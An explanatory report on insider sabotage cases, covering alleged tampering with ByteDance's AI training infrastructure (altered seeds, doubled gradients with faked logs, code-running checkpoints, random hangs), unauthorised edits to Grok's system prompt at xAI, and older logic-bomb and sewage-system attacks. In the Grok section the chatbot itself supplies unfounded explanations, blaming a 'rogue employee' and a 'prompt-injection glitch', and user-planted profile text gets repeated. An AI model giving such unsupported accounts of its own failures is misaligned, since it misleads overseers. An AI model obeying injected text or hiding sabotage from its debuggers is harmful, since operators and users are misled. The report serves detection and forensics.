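ByteDance has confirmed fairly little. In October it said that the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of one research project, as translated in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*. It said that this had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large models. When the lawsuit became public, however, Mo and Goh of Reuters described the target as infrastructure for training large language models. The projects that the colleagues name were for generating images and video.

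Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* describes an internal notice of 5 November, which said that Tian had tampered with code because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance had also reported him to his university and to two Chinese anti-fraud business alliances.

ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan in tort damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. The court found a breach of contract, which it could have done based only on the acts that Tian admits, since an intern who deliberately stops a colleague's jobs has very likely broken the terms of his internship. The ruling therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the court accepted ByteDance's version of events.

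The detailed accusations come from colleagues. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an anonymous report written to persuade researchers to reconsider the prize, accuses Tian of attacking at least two projects over five months. It remained unsigned and was the main public list of alleged methods for almost two years. On 13 October 2026, less than 13 hours after Tian told his story on a podcast, a longer statement naming five witnesses appeared. iFeng checked three of the names against public profiles and found two joint first authors of Goku among them. This makes it much more likely that the witnesses were there, but their own work had suffered, and they share a grievance.

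They say the sabotage began in March 2024 with LlamaGen, an image generator that another intern led on fewer than 100 GPUs, and spread to Goku in April. They also accuse Tian of faking his own results. They say the model he gave the team to test every day was really PixArt, a free model from elsewhere, and that his software silently added "City" to every request so that nobody could compare the two. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a second column on the case, notes that no technical evidence for this is public. Tian allegedly packaged the software as a compiled program, so the engineers who installed it could not read what it did.

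Tian's account has apparently changed. A company insider cited in Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024) said that in 2024 he repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and reported the alleged defamation to the police. The insider was speaking for ByteDance, which was suing Tian. On the podcast, Tian said that he had never denied his actions or blamed anyone, and that he had gone to the police, after checking with ByteDance, to find out who was posting about him online. The police report would show what he told them.

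Tian now admits to less than the company alleges. He says a new intern first took other people's GPUs and then began killing their jobs, and that complaining to the team leader didn't help. He admits that he had ChatGPT write a program that stalled or stopped this intern's jobs, and that he used it about five times in roughly ten days. He called this a "vigilante act" and accepts that it was wrong. But his account can't explain training that kept running but quietly went wrong, or faults that began in March. Either someone else caused those problems, they were ordinary faults, or he is leaving something out.

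### Why the changes would look like ordinary faults

Most of the alleged sabotage was in PyTorch, the software library the team's training code ran on. Each training machine had a copy inside a Docker container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. The team's Git repository tracked the team's own code but not the library files in the containers, so edits to those files left no commits. Huxiu adds that, according to the colleagues, Tian used administrator rights to replace the files and then reset their modification times to the original values.

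One of the alleged edits changed the random seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices. With a fixed seed, a training run shuffles its data in the same order every time, so engineers can replay the run and see whether a fault returns at the same point. The edited file used the current time in nanoseconds as its seed, so every replay shuffled the data differently and a fault that had appeared once might never recur.

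Another edit changed gradient clipping, which shrinks updates to the model when they are too large. The altered version doubled every update and logged normal values. Engineers who saw the error rate jump would have checked the log and ruled out the actual cause. Such jumps also happen without tampering, because of bad data or a learning rate that is too high.

Four of the files that the colleagues describe had the names 18, 19, 20 and 21. The names stood for probabilities, from 1 in 2¹⁸ to 1 in 2²¹, that a process would behave as if it didn't belong to the group when the machines exchanged results. The other processes then waited for it and the whole run hung. To see what such a small probability does, suppose that a run has 1,024 GPUs with one process each, and that they exchange results once per step, every five seconds. At 1 in 2²¹ the run hangs about once in 2,048 steps (2²¹ / 2¹⁰),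 or just under three hours. An engineer who tests one suspicious machine with eight GPUs would have to wait about 262,000 steps, or 15 days, to see the same fault. (The step time and the number of GPUs are invented.)

Hardware fails often enough to hide sabotage of this kind. Meta's Llama 3 paper, which Huxiu cites, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a run on 1,024 would stop about every two days. The colleagues say that Goku's runs at first stopped every day or two, and later could not last two or three hours. Each failure looked normal, but failures became far more frequent than Meta's rate would suggest. That was a reason to look for a cause, which could have been a faulty network switch or a bad software update rather than sabotage.

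The repairs may also have destroyed evidence. When one machine in a hundred misbehaved, the team restarted it and the problem went away. If the restart created a fresh container from the original package, it deleted any edited files.

### Checkpoints that run code when loaded

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training so that the run can resume after a failure. Many checkpoints use pickle, Python's standard format for saving data. A pickle file can include an instruction to call a function, which Python carries out while loading the file. CC11001100, a pseudonymous security researcher, demonstrated this in a 2024 forum post, *蹭热度:分析了一下这两天比较火的字节跳动实习生大模型训练集群投毒用到的漏洞的原理*, with a checkpoint that opened the calculator on a Mac. The same method can start a program that lets an attacker log in later, and *Ethical Challenges* accuses Tian of creating login backdoors this way.

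Attribution is difficult because the hidden code runs under the account of whoever loads the checkpoint. If engineer A plants the code and engineer B resumes the run, the training machine's logs show B's account starting the malicious program. To find A, an investigator needs to know who last wrote to the checkpoint file, and only the storage system could have recorded that.

Many articles link the case to one flaw. Wu relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and publishes software for using them. CC11001100 identified it as CVE-2024-3568 in the public catalogue of software flaws. When another user asked how he knew, he said most people discussing the case online mentioned this flaw, and that only the person involved knew what had really happened.

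CVE-2024-3568 also fits poorly with the colleagues' account. They say the altered library was PyTorch, but the flaw is in a function that loads checkpoints for TensorFlow, a rival framework. PyTorch's own loading function could also run code from a pickle file, as its documentation warned, so an insider who could write to colleagues' checkpoints would not have needed the flaw. ByteDance is not known to have confirmed that anyone used it.

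### The records said to identify Tian

On the morning of 30 July, according to Huxiu, a team member found the altered random seed in the container on one machine. The login records for that machine listed only its owner and Tian. When the team leader asked Tian why he had logged in, he said he wanted to study the code. The next day another colleague found the numbered scripts in Tian's personal directory.

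If the colleagues report his answer correctly, it is stronger evidence than the login record, because it confirms that he was using the account himself. It doesn't show that he edited the file. The owner had also logged in, and the colleagues describe a backdoor on the shared disk that ran any text placed in a certain folder as a command. Anyone who knew about that folder could presumably have changed the file without logging in to the machine.

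The scripts in his directory seem more damning, but a colleague could have put them there. According to the second Huxiu column, the shared storage let members of the group read and write each other's directories, to avoid keeping many copies of several terabytes of data. Linux records an owner for each file, normally the account that created it, but anyone with administrator rights can change that too.

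Shared access therefore made the denial that the insider attributes to Tian somewhat plausible. For it to be true, another intern would have had to edit a file on a machine that Tian happened to have logged in to, and also plant a set of scripts in his directory. This is possible, but it requires either bad luck or a deliberate effort to frame him. The denial is much less plausible now that he says he had a program written to interfere with a colleague's jobs. His admission doesn't establish who altered PyTorch for the whole team. His ChatGPT history from that summer would be a useful record, because it would show what kind of program he asked for and when.

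The March sabotage of LlamaGen is different because it left a commit. LlamaGen relied on T5, a ready-made model that turns text into numbers, and Tian supplied T5's output. The colleagues' statement reproduces code that they say he committed to ByteDance's internal GitLab server. The code mixed random noise into T5's weights and then restored their overall scale. Training went badly until LlamaGen's author downloaded a fresh copy of the weights, and nobody suspected at the time that a person had caused the problem. Researchers sometimes add noise on purpose, for example to test how robust a model is, so it matters a good deal whether Tian told the people who were using the weights. GitLab's push log would show whether the commit came from his account.

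That code is public, at least in the form the colleagues present. The login records and the GitLab server's logs don't appear to be public. The statement urges investors to consult the original records before investing in Tian's new company. ByteDance presumably gave some of this evidence to the court.

The claim that Tian attended the meetings held to find the fault began as gossip. Rogelberg cites social media posts from October 2024 saying that the intern went to them "pretending to be clueless". *Ethical Challenges* repeats the claim and adds that he refined his code to evade the checks his colleagues planned next, and the named witnesses now say the same. During the worst months, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the runs around the clock and met every morning and evening. Tian ran a large training project on related infrastructure, so his attendance would have been normal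 whether or not he was guilty.

Refining the code, as alleged, would be strong evidence of intent, because nobody adapts an accidental fault to a colleague's debugging plan. To prove the refinement, an investigator would need dated versions of the scripts to compare with the minutes of the meetings. The files' modification times would not be enough, because somebody was allegedly resetting them. Regular snapshots of the storage system, which many companies keep as backups, would be much harder to alter.

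Attribution on a shared cluster can be much simpler, as in a criminal case from the same city. According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), an engineer surnamed Wang logged in to a cluster that his department had been told to stop using. He used the highest administrator rights to start a forced deletion of another department's files, then went home. The deletion ran for 17 hours and destroyed 89 terabytes, including training data and models. Wang had used his own old account and admitted deleting the files, but said he thought nobody needed them. Prosecutors countered with chat messages in which he had promised to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines and, more than a month after the deletion, wrote that he would dare to do it again. In March 2026, a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

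Nothing comparable about Tian's intentions is public. Lawyers quoted by TechNode in 2024 thought criminal charges were possible if the evidence showed intentional damage, but two years later the reported proceedings are still civil.

### What would have recorded the changes

Ordinary code review would have covered only one of the alleged changes, the noise in the T5 weights. The others happened outside the repository, and tracing each one requires a different kind of record.

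| Alleged change | Commit in the team's repository? | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the T5 weights | Yes, according to the colleagues | A comparison with the published weights |
| Edited PyTorch files | No | A comparison with hashes kept on another system |
| Seed taken from the clock | No | A log of the seed that each run actually used |
| Doubled updates with normal log values | No | A second measurement by separate code |
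| Code hidden in a checkpoint | No | A log of every program that a training job starts |
| Commands placed on the shared disk | No | The storage system's log of who wrote each file |

Comparing hashes would probably have been the easiest of these. Every official PyTorch package comes with a list of hashes for its files, and a short script could check the installed files against that list before each run. Resetting a file's modification time doesn't change its hash. The list has to be stored where the engineers can't edit it. A build attestation for the container would not have helped by itself, because the edits came after the build.

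None of these checks identifies a person. Linux can log each write to a protected file with the account that originally logged in, even if the user later switched to administrator rights. But when engineers enter a container through Docker's own commands, the log often omits that original account, and everyone inside the container may be working as the same administrator, which is in practice an unintended shared account. To identify the person, the company would also need to log who opened each container session and immediately send that log to another machine.

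Some of the changes are easier to prevent than to trace. Checkpoint formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and can't run code. Since version 2.6, released in early 2025, PyTorch's loading function has refused by default to run arbitrary code from pickle files. Neither safeguard would stop someone from adding noise to the numbers in a checkpoint.

*TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* cites an industry insider who said that ByteDance had failed to isolate permissions during training, and that real-time monitoring could catch abuse but was expensive. Huxiu adds that the company's security team monitored for outside intruders and leaked data, but not for employees secretly sabotaging their colleagues' experiments. Isolation is harder in research than in most office work because engineers who debug large training runs regularly have to patch PyTorch, but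 they don't need to patch each other's copies. The team could have given each project its own container and made shared files readable by everyone but writable only by their owner, which would have avoided duplicating terabytes of data.

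## xAI 2025: unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

At ByteDance, the alleged sabotage was buried in library files and checkpoints. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it was a matter of a few lines of English. The company's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on Musk's social network X. Twice in the first half of 2025, somebody edited its system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before a user's message, and xAI then disowned the edit. It blamed an unnamed employee for the February change and has never publicly identified who made the one in May. (xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) use its latest name.)

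### The February change

Shortly after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a user asked it to print the instructions it followed when deciding who spread the most disinformation on X. According to eWeek, the reply included an instruction to ignore all sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that Grok had been naming both men.

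Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying that an employee had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin added that Musk wasn't involved, and that the team removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. According to eWeek, he also told users that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help. If so, the change was deliberate and unapproved, but the employee didn't mean to harm the company. xAI didn't name the employee, so nobody outside could ask for their account.

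Babuschkin's posts are a little unclear about whether anyone reviewed the change. He said that the employee made it without asking anyone, but also that code reviewers had missed it. Both can be true if the instruction was one line in a larger update that somebody approved without reading closely. In that case, xAI's records should identify a reviewer as well as an author. A former xAI engineer quoted by VentureBeat asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review, and three months later it became clear that they could.

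### The May change

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies on unrelated topics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary and received a reply explaining "white genocide" and discussing an anti-apartheid song. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a similar reply to a picture of a dog. When users complained, Grok apologised and immediately returned to the subject. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

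xAI published a statement late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters for more than a day. It said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This violated the company's policies and "core values". The company had investigated and reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and admitted that its code review process for prompts "was circumvented".

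As Neowin notes, xAI didn't disclose who was responsible. It also didn't identify the account, explain how the change got past review or give a motive. Its statement doesn't quote the added text. Users tried to recover the text by asking Grok, and The Decoder reproduces one version, but a chatbot can invent instructions it never received.

xAI didn't say when it restored the old prompt, so outsiders can't check whether the altered one was still running on 15 May, when Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that Grok's response was a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly told it to distrust mainstream narratives. The time xAI gave for the change is also ambiguous. It wrote "PST", but California was on daylight time in May, so a literal reading would put the change an hour later by local clocks.

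xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee had done so. Many people remember the culprit as a "rogue employee", a phrase that WSVN traces to a reply Grok posted under xAI's statement. Grok presumably had no access to xAI's login records, so its reply is not evidence of who made the change.

### Why a system prompt is an easy target

A language model computes each reply from a single text, which the chatbot's software assembles by putting the system prompt before the conversation. If somebody edits the system prompt, the next reply to every user can change, even though the model weights stay the same.

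An insider can edit a prompt in a minute, but getting a similar effect through training would require processors, data and time, and the insider would have to release a new weights file with a new hash. Some companies keep the prompt in their main repository, where an edit leaves a commit. Others keep it in a settings database or on an administration page, where an edit may involve no commit or build. A deployment gate would catch such an edit only if it covers configuration as well as code. xAI has not said where it stored Grok's live prompt.

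Small edits can have large effects. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to be willing to give "politically incorrect" answers. The Decoder reports that The New York Times put the same political questions to different versions of the chatbot, and that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt didn't control everything. An edit's effect also depends on the model's training. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, argued that a small prompt change could not make other companies' models racist.

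Sabotage is easier to recognise in a prompt than in a model's weights, because anyone can read a prompt. An engineer who found the May instruction could see that something was wrong without being an expert, whereas noise in a set of weights looks like any other numbers. The May change was also so crude that users noticed it the same day. An instruction to trust one kind of source slightly less would be much harder to notice from the replies. Users found the February instruction by getting Grok to print it.

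### A rogue employee or an order from above

Platformer raised the possibility that Musk or one of his lieutenants had meddled with the prompt. Musk had repeatedly promoted the claim about South Africa, and the February change had also worked in his favour. Less than a week before WSVN's report, the Trump administration had admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees.

But every xAI employee knew Musk's views too. Someone could have made the change to please him without being asked, which is close to the motive Babuschkin described in February. Someone who disliked him could have done it to make him look ridiculous. The change embarrassed the company, which fits sabotage, but a badly worded order from xAI's leadership could have had the same effect.

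The hour of the change is weak evidence. Suppose a rogue employee was twice as likely as someone following an order to make the change in the middle of the night. An investigator who started at 50% for each explanation would move to 67% for the rogue employee (2 / (2 + 1)). 3:15 a.m. in California is also late morning in London, so the hour means little unless the investigator knows where the person was. Skipping review doesn't distinguish the two explanations much better. An employee who expected a refusal would avoid review, but so might one who had an order from the owner and saw no reason to wait for a colleague.

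xAI's own word, "unauthorized", would seem to exclude an order from Musk, but it comes from a company that he controls. In February Babuschkin explicitly denied that Musk was involved. The May statement doesn't mention him. Some later evidence concerns the general direction of the company. In February 2026, Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch* relayed an anonymous former employee's claim that Musk was actively trying to make Grok less restrained because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. That makes pressure from above somewhat more believable, but the former employee was not talking about the May change.

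xAI probably has the records that could answer the question. Its logs should lead from the change to an account and a device, and messages from the hours before might show whether anyone had asked for it. None of this is public. The people who would have to examine it also work for one of the people under suspicion, so an outside investigator would be needed to make the answer convincing.

### The three remedies

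xAI announced three remedies in its May statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

Publishing the prompts lets people criticise the instructions that xAI chooses to give. It does much less to reveal a secret change, because the published file is a copy, and an insider who altered the live prompt would be unlikely to update it. Willison wrote in July 2025 that xAI updated the repository by hand and that this was "clearly not adequate". If the serving system automatically published every prompt, along with a hash of the text in use, a secret change would be much harder to hide, though outsiders would still have to trust that system.

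A chatbot's answers can also change without an edit to its prompt. In April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, even when asked in several ways. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control on the server, neither of which would appear in a prompt history. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for transparency about such controls too.

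Compulsory review would address the May problem but not the February one, in which reviewers apparently saw the update but missed the line. xAI gave no technical details of its new checks and didn't say how many people must approve a change or whether administrators and executives are exempt. If Musk could order an exception, the rule would not protect against an order from above.

A monitoring team can limit the damage, but it can't identify who caused it. xAI's team seems to have had its first serious test on 8 July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours, so until about 3 p.m. the next day. The Grok team said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, so the update stayed live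 for at least three hours after that. If xAI had set up the monitoring team by then, this was a poor result, because the team was supposed to make responses faster.

### The public prompt history and later incidents

The public prompt history began after the May incident, so it can't show that change, but it can be compared with what happened later.

| Incident | Cause given | Public prompt history |
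|---|---|---|
| July 2025: antisemitic posts | Musk said Grok was too compliant with users; the Grok team later blamed an update that revived old instructions | Doesn't contain the instructions that the team blamed |
| July 2025: Grok 4 calls itself Hitler and looks up Musk's opinions | Web searches | Contains the corrections |
| November 2025: extravagant praise of Musk | "Adversarial prompting" by users | Last updated that month |
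| August 2026: false accusations against Musk | A "prompt-injection glitch", according to Grok | No update since November 2025 |

The causes are nearly all different, which isn't suspicious by itself, because a chatbot that reads posts from a social network can fail in all these ways. CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted* quotes Musk's explanation of the antisemitic posts. His explanation is compatible with the team's, since one of the revived instructions was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

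That July incident is the clearest case in which the public history did not match the running system. PolitiFact reports that over the preceding weekend xAI had added public instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Willison at first suspected those lines, but on 12 July the Grok team blamed other lines, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The team had found them through ablations, removing instructions to see whether the behaviour stopped, which is a reasonable way to link an instruction to a chatbot's behaviour. Willison then checked the published history and found that the quoted line had never been in it.

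The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, and nothing public suggests that anyone revived the old instructions on purpose. According to Engadget, xAI said an update to other code had unexpectedly brought them back. The public files are templates with blanks and conditions. A program builds the prompt from them, so the prompt that reaches the model can change without any edit to the files. xAI didn't say who wrote the old instructions, who made the update or who reviewed it.

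The Grok 4 incident went better for xAI. When users asked about controversial subjects, the model sometimes searched X for Musk's views. The Decoder notes that its official prompt contained no instruction to do this, though the behaviour looked like the result of another one. xAI explained that the model could identify its maker and searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could agree with them. Willison (2025) could link to the public commits that corrected this, and he noticed when xAI later added three words to one of the corrections.

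He discusses the text of those commits but not the names on them. A Git author name is weak evidence, and here even a correct one may only be that of the person who copied the prompt to GitHub. An investigator would need xAI's internal logs to identify who changed the live prompt.

In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as xAI was then called, showed updates to other projects that month but none to Grok's published prompts since 18 November 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, an undated page on an independent tracker, also lists the last commit as six months old. Grok's instructions are very unlikely to have stayed the same for ten months, so the public copy was probably out of date.

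It was therefore little help with the incidents of 2026. Early that year, users made more than a million sexualised images with Grok, including some of real women and children, according to Liberal.gr. In August, users found that Grok would repeat the text of account profiles, so they filled theirs with false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination, which required no insider. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* found no formal statement from xAI about the August incident. The explanation in the headline came from Grok, as did the "rogue employee" explanation of May 2025.

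## Omega, Maroochy and Tesla: sabotage of automated machinery

Anyone who read Grok's altered prompt could see what was wrong with it. When a factory machine stops or a sewage pump fails to start, the cause is less obvious, because machines also break down on their own. Investigators must first work out whether a person caused the failure, and then who. They did both at Omega Engineering in 1996 and in Maroochy Shire in 2000, and each case ended in a conviction. Much less evidence is public for two later cases at Tesla.

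### The deleted programs at Omega

Omega Engineering made measuring instruments for customers such as NASA and the US Navy. At its plant in Bridgeport, New Jersey, one file server stored the programs that ran the manufacturing machines. When the first worker logged in on 31 July 1996, the screen showed a message about fixing part of the server, and then the server crashed. About 1,200 programs had disappeared. *Case Study of Insider Sabotage* (Gaudin, 2000) describes how the plant manager, Jim Ferguson, kept the machines running on the programs loaded the day before. Some machines ran for days and others for weeks, until they ran out of raw material or had made too much stock. The U.S. Department of Justice put the total damage at more than $10 million.

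Omega suspected Timothy Lloyd, the network administrator it had fired three weeks earlier. Sloviter (2001), one of the judges in his case, summarised the trial evidence in *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd*. The prosecution argued that Lloyd had left behind a time bomb, a logic bomb set off by a date. The defence argued that the deletion could have been accidental or the work of another employee, and that Lloyd had no direct access to the system after Omega fired him.

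To find the cause, Greg Olson of Ontrack, a data recovery company, searched a copy of the damaged server for common deletion commands and pieced together six lines of code. The code checked whether the date was later than 30 July 1996, switched to the server's storage, logged in to an account called 12345 and opened a shared folder. It then ran a program called FIX.EXE on every file and purged the deleted files so that nobody could restore them. Olson tested 670 programs from the drive and found that FIX.EXE was a Microsoft deletion tool, altered to display "fixing" where it normally displayed "deleting". (Sloviter's summary gives the name FUSE.EXE to the string of commands.)

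Olson then set up a copy of the server and changed its clock. When he logged in with the date set to 1 January, 30 April, 29 July or 30 July, nothing unusual happened. With the date set to 31 July, the server deleted everything while the screen reported a repair.

This experiment made an accident very unlikely, because disk failure doesn't depend on the date. The false message was also good evidence of intent, since someone clearing out old files would have no reason to disguise what the program was doing. Neither finding identified who had written the code.

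### Who could use account 12345

According to Gaudin, when the first user logged in, the code automatically opened account 12345 as well and used it to delete the files. That user had only started the day as usual. Account 12345 had full rights over the server and no password, so it was in effect a shared account that anyone at the plant who knew about it could have used.

The prosecution's witnesses said that Lloyd was the only person with full access to the server. But under cross-examination, one technician who had tried to recover the files acknowledged that at least seven employees had such access. Another said he had obtained it from somebody at Omega after Lloyd left, though he wasn't sure who. A defence witness who had helped install the network testified that everyone who logged in had full rights. If seven people could have planted the code, access alone could not show that Lloyd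 did it.

The case against Lloyd therefore depended on evidence from outside the network. Ferguson had repeatedly asked him for the missing backup tapes, and Lloyd said he didn't have them. When Secret Service agents searched his house in August, they found two. One was labelled with Lloyd's name and the date 1 July, when he had taken out Omega's backup. Somebody had erased both tapes the day before Ferguson came to the house to ask for them. The tapes don't prove that Lloyd planted the time bomb, but it would be quite a coincidence if he had kept and erased the backups just after someone else deleted the originals.

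Olson also found the same six lines on a hard drive from Lloyd's house. The strength of this evidence depends on which drive it was. Sloviter writes that the agents recovered a "master hard drive from the file server" among other Omega property, but doesn't specify which drive contained the code. If it was the server's drive, the code would show only what had been on the server. But Computerworld's *The Omega Files* (2000) describes a personal drive that also held Lloyd's letters and his chequebook software. Code on that drive would be much stronger evidence against Lloyd, because a colleague would have had to get at his own files to put it there.

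The time cards were weaker evidence than they may have seemed to the jury. Olson had found three earlier versions of the code, dated 21 February, 21 April and 30 May, which the prosecution called tests. Lloyd's time cards showed he had stayed late on those days "or just days earlier". (21 April was a Sunday, which may be why the prosecution needed some leeway.) Suppose, to take an invented figure, that an administrator stays late on two working days in five. He then has about a 6% chance (0.4³) of staying late on three particular days. But if a late evening on any of the three working days before also counts, each date has an 87% chance of matching (1 − 0.6⁴), and all three match 66% of the time. A match this loose would be weak evidence against anyone who often worked late.

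The test dates were more useful against the defence's argument about motive. Lloyd's lawyer said his client had no reason to sabotage the company before it fired him without warning. If the tests were Lloyd's, he had been preparing for at least five months. He had also begun interviewing for another job in June. On the day of the crash he told his prospective employer that "everybody's job at Omega is in jeopardy". He might have heard about the crash from a friend by then, so it would have been worth establishing when they spoke.

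Investigators also considered Raymond Nabb, a friend of Lloyd's who resigned from Omega on the day of the crash. Agents searched his house and found nothing connected with the crash. He also passed a lie detector test, which is poor evidence either way.

In May 2000 the jury convicted Lloyd of computer sabotage and acquitted him of transporting stolen goods. He has maintained his innocence. The trial judge ordered a new trial after a juror told the court that she had seen a news report about the Love Bug, a computer virus, during deliberations. Computerworld's *Court reinstates guilty verdict on computer saboteur* reports that the appeal court restored the conviction, and its *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison* covers his later sentence. The appeal was about the juror, so the judges did not need to decide again whether Lloyd had written the code.

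### Maroochy's false pumping station

Everything at Omega failed in one morning, whereas the sewage system in Maroochy Shire, on the coast of Queensland, Australia, developed a series of small faults. Pumps didn't run when they should have, alarms didn't reach the control centre, and the central computer lost contact with some of the 142 pumping stations. Each station had a small computer that controlled its pumps and exchanged messages with the centre by radio. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, had installed the system. The contractor's site supervisor, Vitek Boden, had resigned in December 1999, and the council turned him down for a job in January 2000.

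Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the start of the attack to late January. Until then, the system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day. The council suspected its new equipment and brought Hunter Watertech back to reinstall and check everything, but the faults continued. The system didn't log its radio traffic, so the engineers couldn't see much of what was happening until they added a logging program in early February. They confirmed on 16 March that a person was responsible.

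For nearly two months, then, people could reasonably have mistaken sabotage for faulty equipment. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, which draws on the court's judgment, dates the first offence to 9 February, which would shorten that period to about five weeks. It also cites Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the water and sewage systems, who said that at first it was easier to blame installation errors. He changed his mind because pump settings kept changing after the reinstallation, in ways the system could not produce by itself.

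The false messages seemed to come from station 14, but when Yager, a Hunter Watertech employee, visited the station, it was working properly and nobody had tampered with it. He then changed its identification number from 14 to 3, so that any messages caused by a fault in the station would carry the new number. On 16 March, messages still arrived under the number 14, so they had to come from another device.

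Yager next altered his program to ignore the false station, and this worked for a while. Then the intruder briefly shut Yager's computer out of the network and began sending messages as station 1. This was even better evidence of deliberate interference, because broken equipment can send nonsense under the wrong number but is very unlikely to switch to a new number just after an engineer has blocked the old one.

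Discovering the sabotage didn't stop it, because the radio network accepted commands from any device that used the right frequency and a valid station number. A station number therefore worked like a shared account without a password. Technicians had to drive around the district operating pumps by hand. Ten days after Yager's discovery, a station overflowed and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage, some of it into a residential area and a tidal canal.

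### What police found in Boden's car

The radio log could show that somebody was impersonating a pumping station, but not who. Some engineers testified that the intruder knew the system in more detail than the council's technical staff were likely to. This suggested that the intruder had worked on the installation, which helped narrow the list of suspects but didn't identify one.

On the evening of 23 April, an intruder using the number of station 4 disabled the alarms at four stations. The intrusions lasted from just after 7:30 until just after 9:00, and police stopped Boden's car at about 10:00. Abrams and Weiss at one point call the stop a coincidence after a traffic violation, but in their fuller account they write that Boden was already a suspect and under police surveillance.

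In the car they found a pumping-station computer, a laptop, a two-way radio and the cables to connect them. Several records tied these objects to the attacks:

| Object in the car | What examiners found | What it linked |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping-station computer | Its number was set to 4, and its serial number identified it as Hunter Watertech's | That evening's false messages to this device |
| Radio | It was tuned to the council's frequencies, and its serial number matched a delivery note to Hunter Watertech | The equipment to Boden's former employer |
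| Laptop | Its start-up and shutdown times were consistent with the attacks that Yager had logged | The earlier attacks to this laptop |
| Control software on the laptop | Last used at 9:31 that evening, and at least 31 times earlier in April | The laptop to the sewage system |

The match between the laptop's times and Yager's log was probably the most valuable of these, because two different machines had made the records and Boden controlled only one of them. Without the log that Hunter Watertech added in February, police would have had nothing to compare the laptop's times with. The laptop also extended the case beyond the evening of 23 April, since the equipment in the borrowed car that night could not have shown who was responsible for the intrusions in March.

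Boden told the police that everything in the car was his and that he used the laptop for study, letters and his family's business. According to evidence at his trial, the control software on the laptop had no practical use except to communicate with the sewage system.

He also argued that malfunctions or staff mistakes could have produced some of the messages. On one day, identical messages had come from stations 0, 99 and 4, and the prosecution blamed him only for the one from station 4. This was a fair objection, because if other sources had sent the same message, its content alone couldn't identify him. Two engineers answered that the messages from 0 and 99 came from staff using the same software to repair the damage. That is plausible, but it means the repair work was adding log entries that looked the same as the sabotage. If each technician had used a number reserved for repairs, the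 prosecution could have told repairs from sabotage more easily.

Further evidence was that the problems linked to the attack stopped when police arrested Boden. However, Idaho National Laboratory reports that the number of faults didn't return to normal until October because the problems had built up over the months. Both accounts could be true if the false messages stopped at once but the altered settings took much longer to find and correct. The fault count alone would not have shown a clear end to the sabotage in April.

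In October 2001 a court sentenced Boden to two years in prison, and he lost his appeal the following year. By the time of the attacks he had left the contractor, and he had never worked for the council. But like an insider, he had a piece of company equipment, a copy of its software and two years of experience with the system. Hunter Watertech could have checked for missing equipment when he resigned, and the council could have changed the radio system to reject devices it didn't recognise.

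### The code changes Tesla alleged in 2018

On 17 June 2018, Elon Musk emailed all Tesla staff to say that an employee had committed extensive and damaging sabotage. He wrote that the employee had used false usernames to change the code of the company's Manufacturing Operating System and had sent large amounts of confidential data to outsiders. The system tracks Tesla's manufacturing processes, so changing its code could in principle disrupt a factory. The employee was Martin Tripp, a technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada.

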